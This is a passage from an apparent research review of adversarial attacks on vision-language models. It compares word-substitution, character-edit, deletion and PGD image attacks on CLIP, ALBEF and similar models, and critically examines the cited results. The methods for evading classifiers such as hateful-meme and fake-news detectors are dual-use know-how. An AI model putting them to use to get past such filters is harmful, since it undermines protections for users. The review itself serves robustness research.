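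On IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler did, while changing fewer words (4.4%) and making fewer than half as many queries (454). TextFooler did better on SNLI's eight-word sentences, where it reduced accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues suspect that choosing replacements from context works less well in very short texts, and suggest combining it with a synonym method. Captions are also short, so the same concern applies to them, yet Yin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues attack joint models with BERT-Attack.

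A cruder method picks words at random and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. It needs no access to a model, but it doesn't search for the most damaging change, so a model that withstands it may still fail against TextFooler. It can also pick the wrong sense of a word. In the chest X-ray study, the random synonym attack produced "The lungs are authorize". It seems to have replaced "clear" using the sense of clearing a plane for take-off.

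Character edits misspell words instead of replacing them. Kapoor and colleagues describe two early methods. HotFlip uses a model's gradients to find the characters that matter most, while DeepWordBug scores words by their effect on the prediction and needs only black-box access. The model often does not recognise the misspelled word, but a reader can easily correct it. Evtimov and colleagues made this kind of edit when they added typos and split words to memes and left the pictures unchanged. Character edits are less likely than a poor synonym to change a text's meaning, but they are easier to spot.

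Studies of retrieval usually allow only one changed word because, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *HQA-VLAttack*, captions are short. One word is about 8% of a twelve-word caption. Questions in VQAv2, a visual question answering dataset, average 6.2 words according to Yin and colleagues, so one word is 16% of a typical question. In RefCOCO, where a model has to find the object that a phrase describes, phrases average 3.6 words, so one word is 28%.

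Limiting the attack to one word also makes it feasible to test every candidate replacement for every word. Liu and colleagues do this and keep the caption whose embedding is least similar to the image's. With the same limit, TextFooler would replace only the top-ranked word. In the example above, it would stop at "canine" and fail, even if replacing "ball" alone would have flipped the label.

Like TextFooler, Liu and colleagues use counter-fitted word vectors to find candidate replacements. They prefer these vectors to BERT's predictions because BERT might fill the gap in "I … you" with either "love" or "hate", which have opposite meanings. They accept any word with a similarity above 0.4, which is looser than either of TextFooler's thresholds, and use BERT-Attack for words that have no counter-fitted vector.

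### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI sentences. On a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), the altered reviews scored 0.91 against the originals and the SNLI sentences 0.86. Grammar ratings fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 for the reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for SNLI. People gave the altered and original texts the same label in 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI cases.

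Morris and colleagues object to the question about similarity because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when their meanings differ. The researchers instead asked ten people per pair to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. In half of them, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. When shown a mix of altered and genuine film reviews, people told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

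Some of the alterations clearly change a review's meaning. In one review, "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive, which is hard to call an error because the meaning had changed too.

Morris and colleagues made the checks stricter to see what happens when an attack has to preserve meaning. They raised the word threshold to 0.9, which allows an angle of at most 26 degrees. They added the grammar checker and required a sentence similarity of 0.98, measured with a different encoder from TextFooler's. Average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three datasets that people judged. The table gives the success rate against BERT, here the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes it to misclassify.

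| Dataset | Original checks | Stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (restaurant and business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold made the most difference. When only one of the strict checks was removed, the attack's success rate on MR was 52.9% without the word threshold, 28.7% without the sentence check, and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

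Morris and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm to test whether TextFooler's greedy search had missed many acceptable replacements. The algorithm used about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27, but under the strict checks it raised success on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0%. BERT thus withstands most substitutions that pass these checks. It may still be vulnerable to faithful rewordings that the checks exclude, such as a paraphrase of the whole sentence.

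*Elephant in the Room* judges TextFooler generally the best of the attacks it compares, and in one setting people found its sentences slightly more fluent than the originals. This is compatible with the results of Morris and colleagues, because an attack can outperform other attacks and still fall short of their standard. The task is also hard for people. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people rewrote film reviews by swapping words, under strict instructions to keep the text valid. Only 58% of the rewritten reviews that fooled the classifier kept their sentiment, according to other readers. The machine-made examples, including TextFooler's, were about as natural and grammatical as the human ones.

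How much a change of meaning matters depends on the task. A film review can lose a detail and still be clearly negative, but details often decide the answer when the task is to compare two texts. People classified 91% of original IMDB reviews correctly and 85% of those altered by BERT-Attack, but on MultiNLI's sentence pairs their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI drop to words that the two sentences originally shared. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people classified only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples from QQP, a dataset of question pairs, correctly. It attributes the errors mostly to poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

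Matching a caption to an image is also a comparison, and a swapped noun can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give an example from entailment. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running, yet TextFooler may replace "kid" with "girl". If the first sentence is replaced by a photograph, the new caption is still true if the child shown is a girl, but false if the child is a boy. In retrieval, the altered caption may fit another picture in the collection better than it fits the original. A search that returns this other picture counts as a successful attack, even though the model has correctly matched the altered caption.

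### Synonym attacks on joint models

We found no published test of TextFooler itself on a joint image-text model, though one may exist, particularly for question answering or retrieval. The nearest equivalent is in *Sparse Black-Box Multimodal Attack for Vision-Language Adversary Generation* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2023), which tested PWWS on classifiers built from CLIP and ALBEF, leaving the images unchanged. Like TextFooler, PWWS greedily replaces important words with synonyms. The MVSA datasets contain social media posts labelled by sentiment, and CrisisMMD contains tweets about disasters in seven classes. The table gives the attack success rate, presumably the share of correctly classified posts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack.

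| Model | MVSA-Multi | MVSA-Single | CrisisMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision transformer | 20.9% | 24.7% | 10.0% |
| CLIP, convolutional network | 17.0% | 26.2% | 9.8% |
| ALBEF | 22.3% | 39.2% | 34.4% |

PWWS needed 56 to 66 queries per post. PSO, a slower search, averaged between 732 and 4,446 queries and raised the success rate by three to nine percentage points.

These rates are far below TextFooler's on text classifiers, but they do not show that joint models resist TextFooler. Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word, compared with TextFooler's 50, and the unchanged image may have been enough for the models to get many posts right. The small number of synonyms also did not guarantee good ones. When Yu and colleagues combined PWWS with an image attack, "Back to school stress: Here's how to cope" became "Back aux tuition stress: Here's modes aux cope".

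For retrieval, Liu and colleagues report results for BERT-Attack with one changed word per caption. They count an attack as successful if the correct match no longer ranks first, apparently considering only queries that the model answered correctly before the attack. On Flickr30K, the attack succeeded against ALBEF in 11.6% of searches for a caption and 27.5% of searches for an image. Against CLIP with a vision transformer, the rates were 28.3% and 39.1%.

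Captions altered to fool ALBEF worked on this version of CLIP in 29.3% and 43.2% of searches, slightly more often than captions altered to fool CLIP itself. An attack that exploited a weakness peculiar to one model should work best on that model. The models may all depend on the same few words in a caption, but the same result would be expected if many of the replacements had changed the caption's meaning.

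## How does changing one input shift a joint model's judgement?

An attack on one input shifts that input's embedding, which changes the model's score. Aligned and fused models differ in how the shifted embedding affects the score.

### The path through an aligned model

In CLIP, changing an image affects its score with a caption only by changing the angle between their embeddings. Suppose each embedding had just two numbers and could be drawn as an arrow on paper. The correct caption points at 0°, a wrong caption at 40°, and the image at 15°. The image's cosine similarity is cos 15° = 0.97 with the correct caption and cos 25° = 0.91 with the wrong one. If an attacker turns the image's arrow 10° towards the wrong caption, the two similarities swap and CLIP gives the wrong answer. Turning it 10° the other way would raise the correct caption's similarity to 0.996 and lower the wrong one's to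 0.82, which widens the correct caption's lead.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so an image embedding can also move in directions that favour neither caption. If the attacker tilts the arrow 60° straight up out of the page, both similarities halve, to 0.48 and 0.45, and the correct caption still scores higher. This may be why Su and Balogh's attacks on CLIP were less effective when they maximized the distance an embedding moved than when they raised the loss for the correct label.

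A synonym attack moves the text's embedding instead of the image's. In retrieval, altering the query changes its similarity to every item in the collection, while altering a candidate changes only that candidate's similarity to the query.

The first step involves only the encoder, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska could attack a private classifier through its public encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* makes the same point about any system that contains a public image encoder. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the disturbance taking a similar path in models that generate text, from the image encoder through fusion to the written answer.

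### The path through a fused model

Zhang and colleagues write the steps in ALBEF and TCL as

e_i = E_i(x_i), e_t = E_t(x_t), e_m = E_m(e_i, e_t)

where x_i is the image, x_t the text, E_i and E_t their encoders, and E_m the multimodal encoder. Changing the image moves e_i and leaves e_t alone, but the joint embedding e_m depends on both and moves too. For visual entailment, a final layer computes the label from the summary token of e_m.

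In a joint model, the same shift in the image embedding can do a lot of damage with one text and very little with another. For example, Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* that Pythia, a visual question answering model, multiplies the image and text embeddings number by number. If an image feature of 2 meets a text feature of 3, lowering the image feature by 1 reduces their product from 6 to 3. With a text feature of 0.5, the same change reduces the product by only 0.5. If the model added the features instead, the sum would fall by 1 in both cases. ALBEF's multimodal encoder combines image and text in a more complicated way, but the effect of an image change still depends on the text.

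ALBEF makes a shortlist from e_i and e_t, then ranks it with e_m, so an attack can spoil a search at either stage. It can push the right caption off the shortlist, so that the multimodal encoder never processes it, or it may leave the caption on the list but disrupt the ranking.

### A late-fusion example

In late fusion, the arithmetic is simple enough to follow in full. Suppose an image classifier gives a score a and a text classifier a score b, where positive numbers favour the correct label and negative ones the wrong label. A final layer combines them:

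score = 0.4a + 1.6b

Before any attack, a = 2 and b = 1.5.

| Change | Image part (0.4a) | Text part (1.6b) | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | Correct |
| a falls to −5 | −2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | Correct |
| a falls to −10 | −4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 | Wrong |
| b falls to −1 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 | Wrong |

When a is −5, the image score supports the wrong label more strongly than it supported the correct one before, but the text score still outweighs it. The label flips if a alone drops below −6 or b alone drops below −0.5. The image score has to fall by 8 and the text score by only 2, because the model gives the image a lower weight than the text. With equal weights of 1, the combined score would start at 3.5 and either classifier's score would have to fall by 3.5, so the model would be safer against text attacks but less safe against image attacks.

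A low weight does not help if the attacker can make a as negative as necessary. If the model first limited a to between −3 and 3, the image part could never drop below −1.2, and no image attack could flip this label. Adding raw scores sets no such limit, but averaging two probabilities does, because each probability must be between 0 and 1.

The other thing that matters is how far each score moves when the input changes. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive a lower bound on the change to one input that flips the label:

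smallest change ≥ lead / (weight × sensitivity)

The lead is the correct label's advantage over its closest rival, here 3.2. The sensitivity is the most the input's score can move per unit of change in the input. If a can move by 10 per unit and b by 1, the bound is 3.2 / (0.4 × 10) = 0.8 for the image and 3.2 / (1.6 × 1) = 2 for the text. The image would then probably be easier to attack, even though its weight is only a quarter of the text's.

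The same formula holds for early-fusion models with a single linear layer, such as the chest X-ray classifier, because their score is also the sum of an image part and a text part. It does not cover transformers that mix the two inputs, as Yang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also measures the size of a change as a distance, which suits pixels but has no obvious equivalent for swapped words.

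The experiment used video clips with sound, not text. A normally trained model classified 64.3% of the clips correctly. PGD on the pictures lowered this to 61.6%, while PGD on the sound lowered it to 11.0%. The model scored 48.0% without the pictures and 23.0% without the sound, so it relied more on sound, the input where the attack did more harm. Attacking the sound also lowered accuracy more than removing it, because the attack pushed the model towards wrong answers.

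A joint model can be accurate on unaltered data and still be too sensitive to a change in one input. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows this for a linear model. Suppose the image and the text both convey the same quantity z, and the correct output is 2z. A model that weights the image by 0.4 and the text by 1.6 gives exactly 2z on unaltered data, and so does a model that weights both by 1. If a fault shifts the text's version of z by 3, the first model is off by 4.8 and the second by 3. Kim and Ghosh find that weighting the shared information evenly is safest against random noise in one source if both sources also contribute equally important information of their own. If one source has more of its own to contribute, the model should take more of the shared information from the other.

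### Aiming at one encoder or at the joint embedding

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) show how much the choice of embedding matters when only one input changes. They attacked ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, using PGD with ε = 2/255 for images and BERT-Attack with one replaced word and ten candidates for texts. They pushed either the embedding from the altered input's own encoder or the joint embedding away from its original position, targeting either its summary token or the whole embedding.

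The table gives success rates in per cent. The retrieval figures are for rank 1 on Flickr30K and, as noted earlier, are probably points of recall lost. For visual entailment, Zhang and colleagues used only pairs in which the image supports the sentence.

| Changed input | Embedding under attack | ALBEF, caption search | ALBEF, image search | ALBEF, entailment | TCL, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
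| Image | Image encoder, summary token | 48.7 | 48.9 | 25.5 | 29.8 |
| Image | Image encoder, full | 59.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 19.0 |
| Image | Joint, summary token | 20.5 | 27.4 | 39.5 | 32.3 |
| Image | Joint, full | 60.0 | 58.7 | 42.3 | 32.9 |
| Text | Text encoder, summary token | 10.1 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Text | Text encoder, full | 7.3 | 16.0 | 20.7 | 27.2 |
| Text | Joint, summary token | 13.7 | 24.0 | 34.4 | 37.0 |
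| Text | Joint, full | 7.7 | 16.8 | 33.2 | 37.2 |

For entailment, attacks on the joint embedding work better than attacks on a single encoder, whether they change the image or the text. This is probably because the model predicts the label from the joint embedding, so a shift in one encoder's embedding affects the label only if it still changes the multimodal encoder's output. For retrieval, attacks on the image encoder work about as well as attacks on the full joint embedding (59.2% and 60.0%), which is consistent with the encoders' role in making the shortlist.

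Zhang and colleagues conclude that image attacks should target the full embedding rather than the summary token. This holds in every comparison for ALBEF, but for TCL's image encoder the summary token was the better target, by 29.8% to 19.0%. They recommend the summary token for text attacks. The retrieval results support this, but for entailment with the joint embedding, the two targets work about equally well.

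ALBEF resisted the attacks better in visual grounding, where it has to find the object that a phrase describes. On the validation set, image attacks succeeded in 5.3% to 16.0% of cases and text attacks in 8.4% to 10.5%. ALBEF chooses among regions that an object detector has already proposed, so an attack has to make another proposed region rank first. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, changing one input hardly altered which parts of the picture most influenced the result.

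CLIP has no joint embedding, so the attacker can only aim at an encoder. These are the results on Flickr30K at rank 1:

| Model | Image attack, caption search | Image attack, image search | Text attack, caption search | Text attack, image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision transformer | 56.2 | 43.7 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| CLIP, convolutional network | 63.3 | 51.6 | 18.5 | 20.4 |

Changing the type of image encoder changes the rates for image attacks by seven or eight points and those for text attacks by about one point. This is expected in an aligned model, where altered text never passes through the image encoder. Zhang and colleagues also compare the first version of CLIP with ALBEF, which has the same type of image encoder, and find no clear difference in robustness. But if the rates are points of recall lost, they depend on how well each model performed before the attack, so this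 comparison is weak evidence about fusion.

These results understate what a white-box attacker can do by changing only the image. Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD on the image using the loss for the correct label. On the entailment task, this succeeded in 77.3% of cases for ALBEF and 72.5% for TCL, compared with 42.3% and 32.9% for the best attack on an embedding. The text results may be too high, because some of the word replacements probably made a true sentence false.

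### Does the untouched input protect the model?

*Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) concludes from early studies of captioning and visual question answering that combining images with language does not in itself make a model robust to FGSM and PGD. One might hope that a joint model would be harder to fool than a model with a single input, because if an attacker alters the picture, the caption still contains correct information that the model could use to make up for the damage. Kim and Ghosh describe this hope for self-driving cars, where a laser scanner still works at night when a camera does not.

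In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene using a colour photograph and a thermal image. Both inputs are images, so the study has no text attack. They report how much of its original performance the network kept, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Attack budgets are in colour steps out of 255.

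| Attack | Changed input | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Colour image | 41.9% | 38.1% | 35.0% |
| FGSM | Thermal image | 54.6% | 38.9% | 34.2% |
| PGD | Colour image | 52.8% | 36.9% | 28.6% |
| PGD | Thermal image | 55.2% | 40.6% | 33.2% |

With one input untouched, the network still lost between 45% and 71% of its performance. The smallest budget is five times the 2/255 common in retrieval studies. At that budget, PGD did less damage than FGSM, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of a failing attack. The network may therefore be even weaker than these figures indicate. Yu, Lee and colleagues conclude that the network is as vulnerable as one with a single input, but they report no results for such a network. They also don't show how well the network would do with only the clean image, which is needed to judge whether that image could have prevented the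 errors.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) make that comparison in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. Their models take three inputs, and the attacker changes one. They also trained separate models on only the two unchanged inputs to measure how well those perform alone. They attacked images with ten steps of PGD, at ε = 8/256 for videos and 16/256 for street scenes, and text by replacing at most one word per sentence. The table shows results for models that join the features of all three inputs. The figures are average precision, a measure of detection quality, for cars and accuracy for the other tasks.

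| Task | Attacked input | No attack | Under attack | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the action's verb in kitchen videos | Video frames | 59.0% | 0.1% | 55.8% |
| Detecting cars | Colour image | 93.5% | 14.3% | 90.4% |
| Sentiment of spoken film reviews | Video frames | 79.8% | 51.2% | 73.4% |
| Sentiment of spoken film reviews | Text | 79.8% | 39.5% | 69.8% |

The clean inputs contained nearly all the information the models needed. A model without the video frames could still name 55.8% of the verbs, but the joint model named almost none when its frames were attacked. The sentiment task has only two labels, so an accuracy of 39.5% is worse than guessing. Some of the replaced words may have changed the opinion the review expressed, which would explain part of that drop but cannot explain the results for pictures.

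Averaging the output scores of three separate classifiers did not help either. Accuracy on verbs fell from 56.8% to 0.3%, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 78.1% to 35.5% under the text attack. One extreme score can outweigh two clean ones. If the clean classifiers score +4 and +4 and the attacked one scores −20, the average is −4. As in the example with 0.4a + 1.6b, the clean inputs protect the model only if something limits the attacked score. Yang, Lin and colleagues also found that attacks made against a single-input model worked on the joint one, so an attacker need not know how the model combines its inputs or what the other inputs contain. The joint models did much better after learning to detect which input disagreed with the rest, so the failure comes from how ordinary training combines the inputs, not from a lack of clean information.

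Both studies altered a whole image slightly. Vishwamitra and colleagues instead deleted small parts of an input, using a program named MUROAN. They call this a decoupling attack. It first deletes image regions and words one at a time and records whether the model's joint embedding changes. It then deletes combinations of the parts that changed the embedding, trying the smallest combinations first, until the model's answer changes. For comparison, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method that looks for small changes to an image, and the Genetic attack, which searches for word substitutions. The table shows how often each attack produced a wrong answer.

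| Model and task | Deletion | Carlini–Wagner (image) | Genetic (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, visual question answering | 100% | 79.8% | 49.3% |
| Model that adds embeddings, hateful memes | 97.3% | 59.1% | 0% |
| MMBT (a transformer), hateful memes | 83.3% | 47.2% | 0% |

Deletion changed an average of 1.2%, 16.9% and 5.7% of the input in the three cases, while Carlini–Wagner changed between 94% and 99.9%. Vishwamitra and colleagues infer that testing with ordinary attacks makes joint models look more robust than they are. The percentages are not comparable, though, because Carlini–Wagner shifts nearly every pixel by an amount that people barely notice, while deletion removes a few parts completely. Deleting a part can also change the correct answer. If someone asks what a man is holding and the attack covers the object, "nothing" is a reasonable reply. The results therefore show how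 heavily the models depend on a few parts of the input, but not how often they misjudge an image-text pair whose meaning hasn't changed.

The individual cases show more about whether one intact input protects the answer. In some, such as questions about one particular object, deleting parts of the image was enough to make the answer wrong. In others, deleting words was enough. In the rest, the attack had to change both, so either input kept the answer right as long as it was intact. Vishwamitra and colleagues do not report how common each kind was. The Genetic attack's complete failure on memes is not clear evidence of strong protection by the image, because the attack may have found few usable substitutes in short captions.

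Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) report a similar result in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*. They ran a black-box search for changes that degrade a model's predictions. In several set-ups, altering both inputs worked at least as well as altering one, and needed smaller changes to each. Leaving one input intact therefore seems to mean that some attacks need larger changes to the other, but it doesn't stop them.

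Wang, Hu and Hong (2023) argue most clearly, in *Iterative Adversarial Attack on Image-guided Story Ending Generation*, that a clean input can protect the output when the other input is attacked. Their models receive four sentences of a story and a picture of its ending, and write the last sentence. In one example, about a company's team-building trip, a text attack changed "team" to "tame" and "work together" to "fight together", but the model still wrote an ending about a good day with friends. Attacking only the picture did not spoil the ending either. Wang and colleagues argue that each input corrected the error in the other.

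The experiment used MGCL, a model designed for the task, and two datasets. The image attack was PGD with ε = 4/255 and twenty steps. The text attack misspelled up to two words or swapped them for replacements from BERT. An attack succeeded if it at least halved the ending's BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases the ending shares with one written by a person.

| Dataset | Image changed | Text changed | Both changed |
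|---|---|---|---|
| VIST-E (photo stories) | 22.5% | 38.5% | 50.4% |
| LSMDC-E (film scenes) | 15.1% | 45.6% | 47.2% |

If the clean picture often protected the ending from a text attack, attacking the picture as well should make a clear difference. Doing so added 12 points on VIST-E but less than 2 on LSMDC-E. BLEU is also a poor measure here, because many different endings suit the same story. Even without an attack, MGCL's endings shared few longer phrases with the human ones. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, MGCL scored 2.3 out of 100 for four-word phrases on VIST-E and zero on LSMDC-E.

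A model can also withstand an image attack because it makes little use of the image. When Wang and colleagues examined attacks that had failed on another model, they often found that the ending had little to do with the picture even before the attack. In such cases, the model has not used the text to correct anything. Comparing the result with that for a blank or unrelated picture would distinguish the two explanations. If the ending stays the same with any picture, the model was ignoring the image, and its resistance to image attacks doesn't show whether it can detect and correct a false one.

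## Is the image or the text easier to attack?

When researchers attack only one input of a joint model at a time, the image is usually easier to attack than the text. Zhang, Yi and Sang found this in retrieval with ALBEF and two versions of CLIP, where attacks could change each pixel by at most 2/255 or change one word of the text. Wang, Hu and Hong found that the text was easier to attack in models that write story endings. Which input is easier to attack depends on how much the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and the task, so neither result holds for joint models in general.

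### Where image attacks do more damage

Evtimov and colleagues found the largest gap when they attacked six classifiers of hateful memes. Three used an image network trained with the rest of the classifier (grid features), and three used a ready-made object detector (region features). They attacked the images using PGD with ε = 0.1.

The text attack is a beam search over character edits. Each round, it makes several variants of the caption, each with one small random edit such as a typo or an emoji, and drops any that differ too much from the original. It then queries the classifier with the rest and stops if one flips the label. Otherwise, it keeps the variants that lower the classifier's confidence most and edits those further. An attacker who has only the training data runs the same search on a similar classifier of their own.

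The table shows the share of originally correct memes that each attack flipped.

| What the attacker has | Image attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 98% (grid), 24% (region) | 25–30% |
| Its training data | 44% | 16–19% |
| Nothing, so makes random changes | 5–8% | 9–15% |

The image is clearly easier to attack when the attacker has full access to the model and the model uses grid features. With region features, which block the gradients, the image attack changed the model's prediction for 24% of memes, slightly fewer than the text attack did, but this figure is only a lower bound on what an image attack could achieve. When the changes were random, the text was easier to attack.

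Even the unlimited edits that made captions unreadable flipped the classifier's prediction on only 25–30% of the memes. With only two labels, a classifier that gets no information from the caption will still label many memes correctly by chance. To flip 98%, an attack has to add evidence for the wrong label, as PGD does.

Evtimov and colleagues report that the classifiers nevertheless depended heavily on the text. This fits Kiela and colleagues' finding that a text-only model beat image-only ones on the same dataset. As in the late-fusion example, an input with a low weight can still be the easier one to attack if the model is very sensitive to changes in it.

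Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, found a similar gap in five detectors of fake news on Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo. They attacked the images with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips a label. They attacked Twitter's texts with VIPER, which swaps characters for lookalikes, and HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose character changes and could alter up to 10% of the characters. For Weibo's texts, they used a search that replaces randomly chosen tokens and keeps the most promising results. They did not run TextFooler. At ε = 0.1, image attacks lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points and text attacks by less than 10.

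A generous pixel budget does not seem to explain this gap, because accuracy was almost the same at ε = 0.01, which is between two and three colour steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The text budget was also loose, since VIPER replaced each character with a probability of 40%, and people could easily spot the result. But VIPER picks its swaps at random and doesn't use the detector to choose them, so HotFlip is the only one of the two Twitter attacks that is reasonably comparable to a gradient attack on the image.

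Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the detectors' reliance on pictures. They tested this by swapping texts or pictures between real and fake posts about the same event. Swapping the texts made little difference, but giving fake posts pictures from real ones reduced accuracy to 6.44%. The detectors may therefore withstand text attacks simply because they make little use of the text.

The image attacks were also fragile. Resizing the attacked pictures to 224 by 224 pixels raised accuracy by more than 30 points. An attacker who posts a picture on a site that resizes uploads may therefore lose much of the effect, unless they plan for the resizing.

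### A result for CLIP that does not support its conclusion

In *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a conference abstract from 2025, researchers attacked CLIP's image and text inputs on the hateful memes data. They concluded that the image side is consistently weaker and that image attacks reduce F1 more than text attacks. These are the F1 scores in their table:

| Attacked input | FGSM | PGD |
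|---|---|---|
| None | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |

The table does not support the conclusion. Text attacks lowered F1 more than image attacks did, by 0.45 points with FGSM and 0.05 with PGD, but both differences are too small to show which input is easier to attack. On a test set of 1,000 memes, a single changed answer moves accuracy by 0.1 points, so a gap of 0.05 in F1 may be due to one meme.

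The researchers also report that image attacks shifted the embeddings further, but the abstract gives no figures. Su and Balogh's results for CLIP suggest that a larger shift would be weak evidence even with figures.

The abstract does not explain how the researchers applied gradient attacks to text. If they shifted the word vectors, both inputs faced continuous attacks, and the near-tie would suggest that much of the usual gap comes from text attacks having to swap whole words. Testing this would require the perturbation budgets, which the abstract also omits.

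In 2026, Rashid and Rivas ran FGSM and PGD on CLIP with the same memes and with a large dataset of suspicious car parts. They found that image attacks caused the most severe and unstable losses, and again named the image as CLIP's main vulnerability. Their text attacks also used gradients, so the finding is weaker evidence about captions that someone could type.

### Models that are more vulnerable through the text

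Some of the best evidence for the opposite view comes from *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (Guan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a white-box attack called JMTFA and tested it on four fused models. ViLT and VisualBERT process image and text as one sequence, while LXMERT and VLE first process them separately.

JMTFA first estimates which words and image regions matter most. A fused model's attention weights determine how much each word or region draws on each of the others. The attack multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, keeps the positive products and combines them across layers into relevance scores. It then runs 40 steps of PGD against the image features with the highest scores. For the text, it runs BERT-Attack but ranks the words by relevance score, and it replaces up to three of them.

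Guan and colleagues used 5,000 questions from VQAv2 and 1,000 pairs from a spatial reasoning test (VSR), in which the model judges whether a sentence about objects' positions matches the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. For VLE, the two pixel budgets were 8/255 and 14/255.

| Model and task | Image, 4/255 | Image, 8/255 | One word | Two words | Three words |
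|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, questions | 55.8 | 58.0 | 18.7 | 34.1 | 51.0 |
| VisualBERT, questions | 52.9 | 53.4 | 28.4 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| LXMERT, questions | 52.4 | 55.5 | 33.9 | 48.7 | 59.5 |
| VLE, questions | 52.8 | 68.1 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 66.5 |
| ViLT, spatial | 23.7 | 38.4 | 15.9 | 26.7 | 36.8 |
| VisualBERT, spatial | 25.4 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 32.0 |
| LXMERT, spatial | 24.5 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 44.1 | 59.7 |

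At the largest budgets, the text attack did better on LXMERT in both tasks and on VisualBERT in spatial reasoning. The image attack did better in the other four rows, though only narrowly for VLE and for ViLT in spatial reasoning. Guan and colleagues conclude that models with separate processing seem to rely more on text, and that text attacks are stronger for spatial reasoning. The figures only partly support these claims. In their discussion, they also give the text attack on VLE a success rate of 80.50%, but in their table this is the rate for an attack on both inputs.

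The text results are probably too high, because many replacements changed the meaning. Replacing three words changes about half of a typical VQAv2 question. Five student volunteers compared 1,000 altered questions with the originals and scored them from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, the average score was between 0.42 and 0.60 for preserving the meaning and between 0.40 and 0.56 for grammar. These scores are hard to reconcile with Guan and colleagues' claim that the altered questions are largely indistinguishable from the originals. The problem may be worse in spatial reasoning, where replacing "above" can make a true sentence false.

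The image attack results for spatial reasoning are probably too low. Guan and colleagues noticed that their image attack was weak on this task, so they changed its loss to include the distance from the correct label. At the same budgets, this raised the success rate of their combined image and text attack from 53–59% to 86–92%. Much of the images' apparent robustness on this task therefore came from the choice of loss.

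### Measuring the inputs on one scale

Once encoders have turned the inputs into lists of numbers, an attacker can run the same method on all of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, did this with PGD, changing the features of one input at a time. They allowed each input the same relative change:

ε_m = λ · ‖x_m‖

Here ‖x_m‖ is the length of the feature list for input m, computed like the length of an arrow. With λ = 0.2, an attack may move the features by a fifth of that length. If the attacker moves them straight along the gradient, the loss rises by roughly the distance times the steepness:

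rise in loss ≈ λ · ‖x_m‖ · ‖∇J_m‖

where ∇J_m is the gradient for that input's features. Suppose the image features have length 10 and a gradient of length 0.03, while the text features have length 4 and a gradient of length 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the loss rises by about 0.06 for the image and 0.08 for the text, so the text is more vulnerable even though its budget is smaller.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested a model that takes video, sound and text, using a sentiment dataset and a humour dataset. Some inputs were clearly more vulnerable than others, and video was the most vulnerable on the sentiment data. To check the formula, they attacked all the inputs but gave more of the attack budget to those with a higher predicted rise in loss. The model classified 21.7% of clips correctly both before and after this attack, compared with 22.9% when the budget was split evenly.

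Every input faced the same continuous attack, and the visual input still did worst on the sentiment data. This counts against the idea that visual inputs look weak only because words are hard to change in small steps. But none of the datasets pairs a photograph with a caption. The attack also starts from the features, so it leaves out the encoders, where a tiny change to the pixels can grow into a large change in the features. It may also produce text features that no sentence would give.

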